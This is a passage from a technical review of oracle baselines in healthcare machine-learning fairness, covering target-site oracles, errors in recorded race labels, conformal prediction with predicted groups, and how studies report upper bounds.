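The bias probably varies a lot between settings. About 44 of VinDr's 6,354 images (0.7%) show a pneumothorax, perhaps 19 of women and 25 of men. If a model misses 30% of cases, the standard error of the gap in miss rates between the sexes is about 14 percentage points. For CheXpert, which has about 19,400 images with pneumothorax, it is 0.7 points. An oracle that picks the best of up to 216 models on VinDr may mostly be picking one that did well by chance.

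### Training on the new hospital's data

Zhang and colleagues trained two target oracles, one on the test site alone and one on all sites, but these did not always beat ERM. The test site was a group of 52 hospitals in the American South for the intensive-care task, predicting death in hospital, and PadChest for the X-ray tasks. The table gives AUROC there.

| Task | Trained on the test site only | Trained on all sites | ERM trained on other sites |
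|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| Eight X-ray labels | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.862 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.718 |

The oracles worked as upper bounds on the X-ray tasks, where none of the eight methods without PadChest data reached either of them. On the intensive-care task, ERM beat the oracle trained on the test site by 0.027, more than the variation between runs would explain. Zhang and colleagues concluded that patients in the South were probably not very different from the rest. ERM also trained on more patients, about 18,000 from three regions compared with 10,827 in the South.

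A simple calculation shows why a target oracle needs a large sample. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the risk of death for one type of patient. The true risk is 20% at the new hospital and 22% at all the others, which have so many patients that their estimate has almost no sampling error. Its squared error is then 0.02², or 0.0004. An estimate from $n$ local patients has an average squared error of

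$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{n}$$

which is lower only if $n$ is above 400. A model that has to estimate the risk for 100 equally common types of patient, each with a similar difference between hospitals, would need 40,000 local patients.

Combining the two sources is better than using either alone if they are weighted well. With 100 local patients, the local estimate is typically off by 4 points and the outside one by 2, while an average that gives the local estimate a weight of 20% is off by about 1.8. Zhang and colleagues' second oracle, by contrast, was trained on all the images simply pooled together. Most came from American hospitals, and on the pneumonia task this oracle did worse than the one trained on PadChest alone. A researcher who wants a strong upper bound should therefore try several weights.

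### Oracles for a later year

Hospitals also change over time. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* describes a widely used sepsis model that was developed on data from 2013 to 2015 and raised many false alarms at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, benchmarked two remedies for such changes. Domain generalisation involves learning patterns that stay the same across earlier periods. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses data from patients in the new period, but not their outcomes.

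In this setting, a target oracle is a model trained on data from the same year as the test. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, trained such models to predict suicide attempts among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They used these models as a baseline rather than an upper bound, which was sensible because two other approaches did better. Models trained only on the test year had a mean AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.800 for models trained on that year and all earlier ones, and 0.815 for their own method, ADAPT. ADAPT forms mixtures of the models from different years, keeps those that still fit the current year reasonably well, and minimises the error in the worst of these cases.

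Suicide attempts are rare, and the models had over 100 inputs, so one year's data was probably too little. Simulations by Xiong and colleagues support this explanation. Each earlier period had 2,000 patients, and the number in the current period varied. A method that borrows from earlier periods did better than training on the current period alone when the current period had 200 patients, but worse when it had 600 or more.

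A target oracle also goes out of date. Xiong and colleagues measured ageing as the loss in AUROC divided by how far the newer model's AUROC exceeds 0.5. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 is therefore a loss of 17%. After eight years, the models trained on a single year had lost more than 17%, while ADAPT had lost 7.65%.

### A target oracle that stayed ahead

In *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the target oracle outperformed every competing method. The paper's new method, ExtraCare, trains on source patients with known outcomes and target patients without them. It tries to separate the features that predict the outcome from those that reveal which population a patient belongs to. The researchers tested it on two collections of American health records, with a different region as the target in eICU and a later period as the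 target in OCHIN.

| Dataset and task | Source data only | ExtraCare | Target oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, next diagnoses (F1) | 61.1% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 87% |
| eICU, heart failure (AUROC) | 84.5% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 92% |
| OCHIN, next diagnoses (F1) | 63.8% | 74.1% | 76.1% | 83% |
| OCHIN, heart failure (AUROC) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 70% |

The design favoured the oracle. According to the appendix, Hu and colleagues chose the target region in eICU because it had the largest difference between training inside and outside the region. In OCHIN, the target period has 120,917 patients and the source period 78,786, so the oracle had more data as well as more relevant data. Its lead over the source-only model therefore doesn't measure distribution shift alone.

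ExtraCare may also have had an advantage from the test data. According to one part of the appendix, the researchers kept the version of the model with the highest F1 on the test set, but according to another, they selected every method on source validation data. If the first account is right, ExtraCare itself used a selection oracle, and the shares in the table are too high.

### Why accuracy oracles say little about fairness

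The scores in that table don't compare groups of patients. One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can have the best accuracy at a hospital and still have a large fairness gap there. They removed patients from the intensive-care data so that the death rate was 60–80% for men and 5–15% for women in the training regions, but 10% for men and 50% for women in the South. They altered the X-ray data similarly, but made pneumonia equally common in both sexes in PadChest. The table below shows results for models that received the patient's sex as an input. The gap is the share of true cases detected among men minus the share among women.

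| Task | Training data | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Test site only | 0.896 | −36.9 points |
| Death in hospital | All sites | 0.826 | +19.6 points |
| Death in hospital | Other sites (ERM) | 0.652 | +53.0 points |
| Pneumonia | Test site only | 0.844 | +3.6 points |
| Pneumonia | All sites | 0.817 | +13.5 points |
| Pneumonia | Other sites (ERM) | 0.669 | +36.5 points |

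For deaths in hospital, the oracle trained on the test site was the most accurate model, but its gap was nearly twice that of the oracle trained on all sites. Being female was a strong sign of risk in the altered southern data, so a model trained there detected many more of the deaths among women. In PadChest, sex carried no such information, and the oracle was both accurate and nearly fair. A target oracle's fairness gap therefore depends on the patterns at the test site, and an upper bound on accuracy does not show how small a gap a model could achieve.

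Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a target oracle can set too high a standard for accuracy as well. They gave each patient an extra input, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0–20% of patients in the training regions and 90% in the South. A model trained on the South can reverse the copy, and it reached an AUROC of 0.963. ERM trained on the other regions reached 0.879 without the extra input but only 0.305 with it, so a method that completely ignored the input would close only 87% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. To close the rest, it would have to use a pattern that might not exist at any other hospital.

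Training on one hospital can also leave very few examples of a small group. In the intensive-care data, about 60 of the Northeast's 2,495 patients (2.4%) are African American. At the region's average death rate, about eight of them would have died. A target oracle for the Northeast would therefore have only about eight deaths among African American patients to learn from, while the South has more than 2,200 African American patients.

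Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital could train a model on its own data and use that, and that such models did better than domain generalisation in almost all of their tests. For a hospital with enough patients and recorded outcomes, a target oracle is a practical option as well as a reference point.

### When the new hospital has no outcomes

Neither kind of oracle is available to a hospital that hasn't recorded outcomes. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate a model's average loss at such a hospital from its patients' inputs alone. They also allow for a second problem, which is that the source hospital may know outcomes only for patients whom a doctor decided to test. Their basic formula gives each source patient with a known outcome the weight

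$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\times\frac{1}{\pi(x)}$$

where the first fraction is how common patients with inputs $x$ are at the new hospital relative to the old one, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the old hospital recorded their outcome.

Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones. Mild cases make up 80% of patients at the old hospital and 50% at the new one, and the old hospital recorded the outcome for half of its mild cases and all of its severe ones. The error among patients with recorded outcomes is 16.7%. The formula gives mild cases a weight of 1.25 and severe cases 2.5. For every 100 patients at the old hospital, 40 mild and 20 severe cases have recorded outcomes, so the estimated error is

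$$\frac{40\times 1.25\times 0.1+20\times 2.5\times 0.3}{100}=20\%$$

which is the true error at the new hospital.

The method assumes that patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals, and that the decision to test a patient depends only on the recorded inputs. Neither can be checked from the data. The method also requires that every type of patient at the new hospital occur at the old one, with some chance of having a recorded outcome. In experiments with eICU records, Ulichney and Coston's full estimator, which adds a correction for errors in the estimated weights, came closer to the true loss than methods that dealt with only one of the two problems.

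A developer could use such estimates to choose between models without a selection oracle. To estimate a fairness gap, she would have to calculate each group's loss separately, which requires knowing every new patient's group.

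## Group information that is wrong or missing when the model is used

Healthcare studies usually assign each patient's group for an oracle from hospital records, and an audit of a model in use has to rely on such records too. They often disagree with what patients or their families report.

In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) compared recorded race and ethnicity with parents' answers for 4,333 children at the three largest children's health systems in Michigan. When a match required exactly the same categories, 41–78% of records matched. Assigning each child a single race and merging the categories into five or six raised the match rates to 79–88%.

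| Health system | Race categories in the record | Match after merging | Black children recorded as Black | No race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 88% | 90% | 2% |
| B | 6 | 79% | 71% | 10% |
| C | 49 | 82% | 91% | 8% |

The records rarely listed a child as Black by mistake, but they missed many who were. System B missed 77 of 265 Black children, and 60 of those 77 had "other" or nothing in the race field. System A classed 33 of 51 Middle Eastern children as white. Freed and colleagues suggest that some staff feel uncomfortable asking about race and enter their own guess. The children were not a random sample, and a different parent might have answered differently.

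Error rates also differ between groups and hospitals. According to *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, US military health records correctly identified 93% of white and 90% of Black service members and retirees, but only 62% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. The records listed no race for about 63% of dependents. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* reports that 26.8% of 561 patients in Kansas City chose more than one race or ethnicity, while their records showed more than one for 11.6%. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that error rates in Florida varied so widely between hospitals that a statewide rate is a poor guide to any one hospital.

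### Labels that arrive late

A patient's race may also be missing at the time of an audit and be added to the record later. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adults in American primary care whose race was eventually reported to a national registry. The registry received it late for 73% of them, with a delay of at least 60 days for more than half.

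Gosciak and colleagues reconstructed an audit for the first quarter of 2018 to measure the effect of late race labels. Just after the quarter ended, the registry had a race for 59% of the 1.8 million patients in the audit. The researchers calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, first with only those labels and then with everyone's race known. Patients with late labels were older and sicker, so the early audit underestimated most of the rates, by 2.15 percentage points on average. Its rate for a common diabetes test among Hispanic patients was 5.56 points too low.

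Errors in the same direction partly cancel when an auditor compares two groups, and the national comparisons changed less than the rates. Local results were less reliable. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13% of the early estimates were off by more than 10 points. Gosciak and colleagues did not test a prediction model, but an audit of one would leave out the same sicker patients.

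They also filled in missing race with BIFSG, a standard method that estimates the probability of each race from a person's names and address. Its AUROC was 0.94 for identifying Hispanic patients and 0.68 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. BIFSG made the rates within groups more accurate for all six outcomes but significantly improved comparisons between groups for only three.

### Groups that the categories hide

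Even an accurate label can be too broad. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) examined 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, where patients could describe themselves as, for example, "Asian" or "Asian – Chinese". They divided four broad racial groups into 26 narrower ones and tested models that predicted admission, a critical outcome (death or intensive care) and a return visit within 72 hours.

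Movva and colleagues found that performance often varied more within a broad group than between broad groups. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital codes as white, received worse predictions than white patients overall for all three outcomes. For every outcome and broad group, at least one narrower group had a significantly different false-positive rate. Some of these differences may be unavoidable, since symptoms and outcome rates also varied between the narrower groups. But an oracle trained on the broad labels has no performance guarantee for Brazilian or Korean patients, and a test that uses the same labels can't show whether it performs worse for them.

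Training on narrower group labels doesn't reliably reduce the differences in performance between narrow groups. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) trained models with Asian and Pacific Islander people labeled as one group, as two, or as more than ten, and always measured the largest difference in true-positive rates between the narrowest groups. The narrowest training labels did not always give the smallest difference. A likely reason is that losses were estimated imprecisely for some of these groups, which may have had only a few hundred people.

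The relevant group may not be demographic. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Demographic groups appeared in 90% of them, most often sex (67%) and race or ethnicity (64%). Only 14% used clinical groups, 5% used features of the hospital or scanner, and none used disability or limited English proficiency.

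Mahamadou and colleagues then interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford and used their answers to identify 11 groups that might be at risk. A clinician worried that a tool for reducing unnecessary blood tests might fail patients on blood thinners, who need monitoring even when recent results look stable. Patients with limited English were among the groups of concern for a tool that predicts readmission. The researchers did not measure whether the tools performed worse for these groups.

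Models can fail badly on groups that aren't defined by demographics. Bissoto and colleagues found 15 clusters of X-rays, across which the share of true cases the model detected ranged from 10% to 98%. In the cluster where it detected 98% of true cases, it also flagged 98% of the healthy patients.

### How far fairness on recorded groups carries over

Suppose a model performs well for every recorded group. Its performance for the true groups can differ only as far as the two sets of patients differ. Let $R_g$ be the model's risk among patients who truly belong to group $g$ and $\hat R_g$ its risk among those recorded in $g$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

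$$|R_g-\hat R_g|\ \le\ d_g\ \le\ \max(a_g,b_g)$$

where $d_g$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, $a_g$ is the share of the true group that the records miss, and $b_g$ is the share of the recorded group that doesn't belong there. The first inequality is the one that limits how much a group's risk can change between hospitals. The second holds because the correctly recorded patients appear in both distributions, and make up at least $1-\max(a_g,b_g)$ of each.

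For Black children in system B, $a$ is 77/265, or 29%, and $b$ is 5/193, or 3%, so the bound is 29 points. If a model were wrong for 10% of the children recorded as Black, its error rate for all Black children could be as high as 36%. That would happen if it were wrong for every Black child the records missed. If it were wrong for 20% of the missed children instead, the rate would be about 13%.

When an auditor compares two groups, the bounds for each group must be added together. The records in system B also missed 13% of white children, so a model with equal error rates for recorded Black and white children could have true error rates that differ by up to 42 percentage points. For false-negative rates, the auditor needs the distances among sick children only, which may be larger or smaller than those among all children.

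The worst-group risk of a perfectly trained oracle can then exceed the lowest possible value by up to twice the largest distance, as with a move between hospitals. With a distance of 29 points, this bound guarantees almost nothing. Simulated errors usually do less damage than the bound allows. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) prove for a simple model that random label errors gradually reduce the benefit of balancing groups until balancing performs no better than ERM. This result may not hold for patients' records, where the errors are not random.

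How misleading an audit is depends on whether the errors in the group labels coincide with the model's own errors. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive a formula for audits that, like those with BIFSG, use each patient's estimated probability of belonging to a group. Let $F$ be the model's overall false-negative rate and $F_W$ the estimated rate for the group. Let ε be the average amount by which the probabilities overstate group membership among the cases the model misses, and ε′ the same among the cases it detects. With enough data, the estimated rate for the group minus the true one is

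$$\frac{(1-F_W)\,F\,\epsilon-F_W\,(1-F)\,\epsilon'}{P(\text{group}\mid\text{sick})}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model misses 200 of 1,000 sick patients. The probabilities of group membership give the correct group size, 120 patients, but place too few of those patients among the missed cases.

| | Missed | Detected | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, true | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Group, estimated | 24 | 96 | 20% |
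| Everyone else, true | 160 | 720 | 18% |
| Everyone else, estimated | 176 | 704 | 20% |

Here ε is −0.08 and ε′ is 0.02, so the formula gives −13 points, the difference between 20% and 33%. The audit reports no gap, although the true gap is 15 points. Nobody can calculate ε and ε′ without the true labels, so Wastvedt and colleagues advise auditors to choose a plausible range for each and report the resulting range of gaps.

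### Prediction sets with true and predicted groups

In some tasks, predicted group labels can work nearly as well as true ones. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested this in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* using conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

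The method needs labelled examples that the model was not trained on, called calibration data. It gives each possible answer $y$ for an input $x$ a score $s(x,y)$ that is higher when the model finds the answer less plausible. It then sets a threshold $\hat q$ so that about 90% of the correct answers in the calibration data score no higher. For a new input, the prediction set is

$$C(x)=\{y:\ s(x,y)\le\hat q\}$$

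The simplest score is one minus the model's probability for the answer. If 90% of the correct answers in the calibration data had a probability of at least 0.3, the threshold would be 0.7, and each set would contain every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. Octadion and colleagues mainly used another score, APS, which adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down to the one being scored.

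Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct answer. In one test on the Waterbirds photographs, an ordinary ERM model had a coverage of 89% overall but only 51% for waterbirds on land, which made up 2.5% of the calibration data. If π is a group's share of the data, and overall coverage is exactly on target, the group's shortfall is

$$\text{target}-\text{coverage}_{\text{group}}=(1-\pi)\,(\text{coverage}_{\text{others}}-\text{coverage}_{\text{group}})$$

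With a target of 90% and a π of 0.025, coverage of 91% for the other groups offsets coverage of 51% for waterbirds on land, so an auditor who looked only at overall coverage would not notice the shortfall.

The remedy is a separate threshold for each group, calculated from that group's calibration examples. This is an input oracle, because the rule requires the background of each new photograph, land or water. It doesn't require the type of bird, because it compares "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on that background and "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on that background. Separate thresholds raised the worst group's coverage from 51% to 85%. Much of the remaining shortfall comes from reporting the lowest of four noisy figures. In a simulation with the Waterbirds group sizes, even a valid procedure had a worst-group coverage of 87%.

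Octadion and colleagues repeated the test with four pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. The worst group's coverage differed between training methods, which included a version of Group DRO, by up to 36 points with one shared threshold but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. For coverage, group labels were therefore much more useful for setting thresholds than for training the model.

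The researchers then replaced the true background, or the true gender in CelebA, with a prediction from the image. The predictor learned from attribute labels in the training data, and they always measured coverage on the true groups. In 30 of 34 comparisons, the worst group's coverage was within 2 points of the result with true groups, and the largest difference was 5.1 points. With the simpler score, 25 of 34 comparisons were within 2 points.

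This oracle showed how much separate thresholds could help, and a developer without group labels for new images could get most of that benefit. But the images were of birds and faces, with attributes that are easy to see. The predictor's AUROC was at least 0.945 in every setting, compared with the 0.68 that BIFSG achieved for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Even a high AUROC did not guarantee a small difference, because one of the four larger differences occurred where the AUROC was 0.999.

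The direction of the mistakes also matters because the groups with the poorest coverage need the highest thresholds. Placing a member of these groups in another group can remove the correct answer from the prediction set, while the opposite mistake only makes the set larger.

Separate thresholds can make the sets less informative even when the groups are correct. In the test with 51% coverage, the average set for a waterbird on land grew from 1.08 answers to 1.28. There are only two possible answers, so at least 28% of these sets contained both and gave the user no information about the bird. Octadion and colleagues also warn that predicting a protected attribute assigns people a sensitive label they haven't disclosed, and that the label is sometimes wrong. They recommend it only if the operator already holds the attribute lawfully, or for internal audits that don't affect decisions about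 individuals.

The paper also reports, as an upper bound, a rule that nobody could use in practice because it needs the correct answers for the test images. The rule raises the threshold according to how far the test scores have shifted from the calibration scores. On three of the four Waterbirds settings, it gave ERM a worst-group coverage of 65%, 78% and 80%. Separate thresholds, which need no test answers, reached at least 85% on all four. The calibration and test images had the same mix of groups in this comparison, so there was probably little shift for the rule to correct. With the simpler score on CelebA, the rule often put both answers in nearly every set, which ensures full coverage but is useless. A rule with privileged information therefore may not set an upper bound if it uses that information to solve a different problem.

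### A model that depended on the true input

An input oracle can also hide a serious weakness. In *When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment*, Cao, Pham and Pham (2026) studied models that outline the heart in ultrasound images. Some of the models also received the cardiac phase, the point in the heartbeat when the image was taken. In the test data, the phase came from frames that experts had marked as showing the heart at its fullest (phase 0) or most contracted (phase 0.4). In a clinic, the model would have to estimate the phase from the image.

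Cao and colleagues therefore tested each model with the true phase, an estimated phase and a random phase on two datasets, CAMUS (50 test patients) and EchoNet-Dynamic (1,276). They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

| Dataset | Model | True phase | Estimated phase | Random phase |
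|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMUS | Simple phase model | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| CAMUS | Strong consistency penalty | 0.906 | 0.264 | 0.038 |
| CAMUS | Weak penalty, noisy phase in training | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.910 |
| EchoNet | Strong consistency penalty | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.160 |

A model with no phase input scored 0.906 on CAMUS and 0.923 on EchoNet. The model with the strong penalty did no better than this model when given the true phase, and it failed on CAMUS without the true phase.

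Two gaps summarise the results:

$$\Delta_{\text{oe}}=\text{Dice}_{\text{true}}-\text{Dice}_{\text{estimated}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{or}}=\text{Dice}_{\text{true}}-\text{Dice}_{\text{random}}$$

The first measures how much accuracy the model loses with the input it would have in use, and the second measures how strongly it depends on that input. For the model with the strong penalty, the two values were 0.642 and 0.868 on CAMUS, and 0.005 and 0.762 on EchoNet. Testing the EchoNet model only with the estimated phase would have missed its dependence on the phase input, which could become a problem if a new scanner made the estimates worse.

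The severe collapse with estimated phase occurred in only one of three training runs on CAMUS. But all three runs scored well with the true phase and badly with a random one, so the model consistently depended on the phase it was given. Cao and colleagues trained each of the other models once.

The penalty encouraged the model to give similar outputs for images at the same phase, and Cao and colleagues say it made the model too sensitive to phase. On validation images, the estimated phase was off by an average of 0.195 for the model that collapsed and 0.194 for the simple phase model, whose performance barely dropped, so a worse estimator did not cause the collapse. Both estimators were poor, since always guessing 0.2 would never be off by more than 0.2.

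Weakening the penalty raised the validation score with estimated phase from 0.316 to 0.894. Once the penalty was weak, two other remedies added little: adding noise to the phase during training, sometimes omitting it, and choosing the final model by its score with estimated phase. The best combination scored 0.906, the same as a model with no phase input, so leaving phase out was the simplest remedy.

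A good outline also doesn't guarantee a good clinical measurement. Cao and colleagues used the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The average error was 39.2 percentage points for the model that collapsed, 9.4 for the one with the weak penalty and noisy phase, and 8.4 for the one with no phase input. The difference between the last two was within the margin of error.

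The study by Cao and colleagues is an analogy for models that receive sex or race when they make a prediction. Cardiac phase is not a demographic label, and Cao and colleagues do not claim to have found unfairness between groups of patients. Researchers could test models that receive sex or race in the same way, by giving them the self-reported group, the group in the hospital's records and a random group.

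For example, the earlier group-aware rule, which calls women with a certain test result healthy and men with the same result sick, has an error rate of 30% when every patient's sex is recorded correctly. The rate rises to 38% if a fifth of the records list the wrong sex and to 50% if sex is assigned at random, so the two gaps are 8 and 20 points. If a fifth of the women's records were wrong and all the men's were correct, the rule would be wrong for 38% of women and 30% of men. The record errors alone would create a fairness gap that a test with the true labels could not detect.

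## How healthcare studies report their oracle baselines

A reader can interpret an oracle's score only if the study explains what information the oracle was given and how the researchers trained it. Eight healthcare studies published between 2023 and 2026 serve here as examples of how this reporting varies. They do not come from a systematic review, so the counts do not describe the field as a whole.

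Several of the eight studies compare a method that trains without group labels with a model trained with them. *BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for networks that learn several diagnostic tasks in turn. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes it using seven training sets with known shortcuts. The first table shows what information each study's reference model is given and what the researchers call the model.

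| Study | Reference model | What it knows, and when | Term used | Same groups in training and test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayasi and colleagues | FairDisCo, an existing fairness method | Skin type, age or sex, in training | "Upper-bound" | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Group DRO | The shortcut (hospital source, sex, chest drain or age), in training | Neither | Yes |
| *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* | Group DRO | Race, sex or age, in training | Neither | Only when all groups are known |
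| Yang and colleagues | Rule that picks a trained model | Fairness gaps at the new hospital, when choosing | "Oracle" | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Same network trained on target data | Target patients' outcomes, in training | "Oracle (Upper Bound)" | No demographic groups in the main results |
| Cao and colleagues | Same model with the true cardiac phase | Phase of the heartbeat, at prediction | "Oracle" | Phase is not a patient group |
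| Masroor and colleagues | Existing fairness methods | Sex, age or skin type, in training | Neither ("Classic") | Yes |
| Ktena and colleagues | Image generator given a group as well as a diagnosis | Hospital or sex, when generating training images | Neither | Yes |

The second table covers tuning, uncertainty and what happened when another method did better. It leaves out the study by Ktena and colleagues because the generators with and without group information are both versions of their own method.

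| Study | Tuning of the reference | Runs and uncertainty | Did another method beat it? | Researchers' comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayasi and colleagues | Not described | Three task orders; standard deviations in the supplement | Not overall, but two did on one skin type | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Shared learning rate; no separate search described | Three runs, with standard deviations | Yes, in three of seven tests | Their method "could even surpass" Group DRO |
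| *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* | One setting, against ten for the new method, in a test with partial labels | Three runs, with standard deviations | Yes, on all three clinical datasets | Methods that use labels may be preferable when all relevant groups are known |
| Yang and colleagues | Chooses from the same models as the other rules | Three runs per setting; bootstrap intervals | No, by design | None needed |
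| Hu and colleagues | Same network as the other methods | Standard errors | No | None needed |
| Cao and colleagues | Same trained model, with a different input | Three runs for one model, one for the rest; approximate paired intervals | A model without phase matched it | "Oracle validation is unsafe" |
| Masroor and colleagues | Same methods and networks | Rank tests; no standard deviations in the main table | Yes, on most averages | Clusters avoid overemphasising small combined groups |

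Only two studies use "upper bound", and in both the label-trained reference model scored best overall. The three studies in which a method clearly beat a label-trained model use neither "oracle" nor "upper bound". Eight studies are too few to show whether researchers tend to drop the term when a method beats the reference. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues kept the more cautious phrase "informal upper bound" even though ERM beat one of their oracles.

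Hu and colleagues also call the model trained only on source data a "lower bound", but an adaptation method can do worse. It is unclear which patients their oracle learned from, because the main text lists the West and Midwest as the target regions, while the appendix lists only the Midwest and puts the West in the training data.

### An upper bound with two advantages

BiasPruner is a method for continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another without access to the old data and can overwrite what it learned earlier. Bayasi and colleagues divided three image collections into tasks with different diagnoses. They split 16,012 skin photographs of 114 conditions into six tasks, with skin type as the group. They split 8,678 skin images, grouped by age, and 19,993 chest X-rays, grouped by sex, into three tasks each.

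BiasPruner starts by encouraging the network to learn shortcuts. It uses the generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer and $q$ is 0.7. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's effect on the network by $p^q$. An example with a $p$ of 0.9 keeps 93% of its effect and one with a $p$ of 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network concentrates on examples it already finds easy. BiasPruner then scores each unit of the network by how much more strongly it responds to easy images than to hard ones. It removes the 60% of units with the highest scores and retrains the rest with extra weight on hard images. The removed units remain available for the next task.

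Alloula and colleagues cite BiasPruner as an example of work that treats methods trained on group labels as an upper bound. Its upper bound, FairDisCo, had an average accuracy across classes of 54.8% on the skin photographs, 89.3% on the images grouped by age and 53.8% on the X-rays. BiasPruner scored 51.2%, 85.8% and 50.7%. But besides giving FairDisCo the labels, Bayasi and colleagues let it learn each task separately, so it had no earlier tasks to forget and did not have to fit them all into one network. BiasPruner's shortfall of three to four points therefore combines the effects of missing labels and continual learning. Training a version of BiasPruner with the labels would have isolated the effect of the labels.

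FairDisCo was also not the best model for every group. On skin type III, it scored 46.8%, while two versions of another continual-learning method, PackNet, scored 49.4% and 48.0%. One version resampled the training images by skin type and diagnosis, and the other reweighted them. Both leads are large compared with the variation between task orders, assuming the supplement's standard deviations are in percentage points. They must be, because some exceed 1 and the scores lie between 0 and 1. PackNet also had group labels, so the result suggests that FairDisCo did not make the best use of them for this group, not that labels are unnecessary.

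BiasPruner also used group labels, though not in training. Bayasi and colleagues chose its final weights partly by the equal opportunity difference on validation data, which measures how far true-positive rates differ between groups and so requires group labels. Their statement that the method does not require anyone to annotate the biases in a dataset is therefore true only of its training.

### Why the share of the gap closed is fragile

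If ERM scores 70, the oracle 73 and the method 72, the method closes 67% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. With the other scores unchanged, that share would be 200% if the oracle's true score were 71, and 0% if ERM's true score were 72. Errors of one or two points are common in tests on small groups, so the same models could produce any of these three results.

The size of the problem depends on the gap. Let $G$ be the oracle's lead over ERM and $s$ the share. If the three scores have independent errors with the same standard error σ, the standard error of the share is approximately

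$$\frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{1+s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

If σ is one point, the gap is three points and the share is 67%, the uncertainty in the share is about 42 percentage points. With a gap of 20 points, it falls to about 6. The approximation becomes unreliable when the gap is not much larger than σ. If the gap could plausibly be zero, the range of plausible values for the share is unbounded.

The results from Luo and colleagues show both situations. Their method, Ada-ABC, trains several classifiers with generalised cross-entropy so that they learn the shortcut, while training a second model to match their predictions where they are right and differ where they are wrong. In the pneumonia data, most sick patients came from one collection and most healthy ones from another. The two sex-based pneumothorax datasets link the disease to opposite sexes. The table gives overall AUROC as a percentage, averaged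 over three runs, and the share calculated from it.

| Task and shortcut | ERM | Ada-ABC | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, source (holds for 99%) | 59.21 | 77.99 | 79.71 | 92% |
| Pneumonia, source (95%) | 67.11 | 79.12 | 79.80 | 95% |
| Pneumonia, source (90%) | 69.84 | 80.07 | 80.23 | 98% |
| Pneumothorax, sex (first version) | 83.75 | 83.59 | 84.93 | −14% |
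| Pneumothorax, sex (second version) | 82.93 | 85.44 | 84.42 | 168% |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 81.39 | 82.61 | 82.60 | 101% |
| Heart disease within a year, age | 72.43 | 74.15 | 62.05 | −17% |

The three pneumonia gaps are all above 10 points, and their shares are similar. The three pneumothorax gaps are between 1.2 and 1.5 points, and their shares range from −14% to 168%. On the chest-drain task, the 1.2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.0, so it is only weak evidence that Group DRO beat ERM. The 101% share on this task therefore does not mean that Ada-ABC achieved everything labels could offer.

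The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Bayasi and colleagues compare BiasPruner with three ordinary baselines, and the share of the gap to FairDisCo that it closes depends on which baseline is used.

| Dataset | Baseline: separate model for each task | Baseline: one model trained on all tasks together | Baseline: one model trained on the tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, skin type | 53% | 84% | 89% |
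| Skin images, age | 33% | 77% | 93% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 74% | 88% | 90% |

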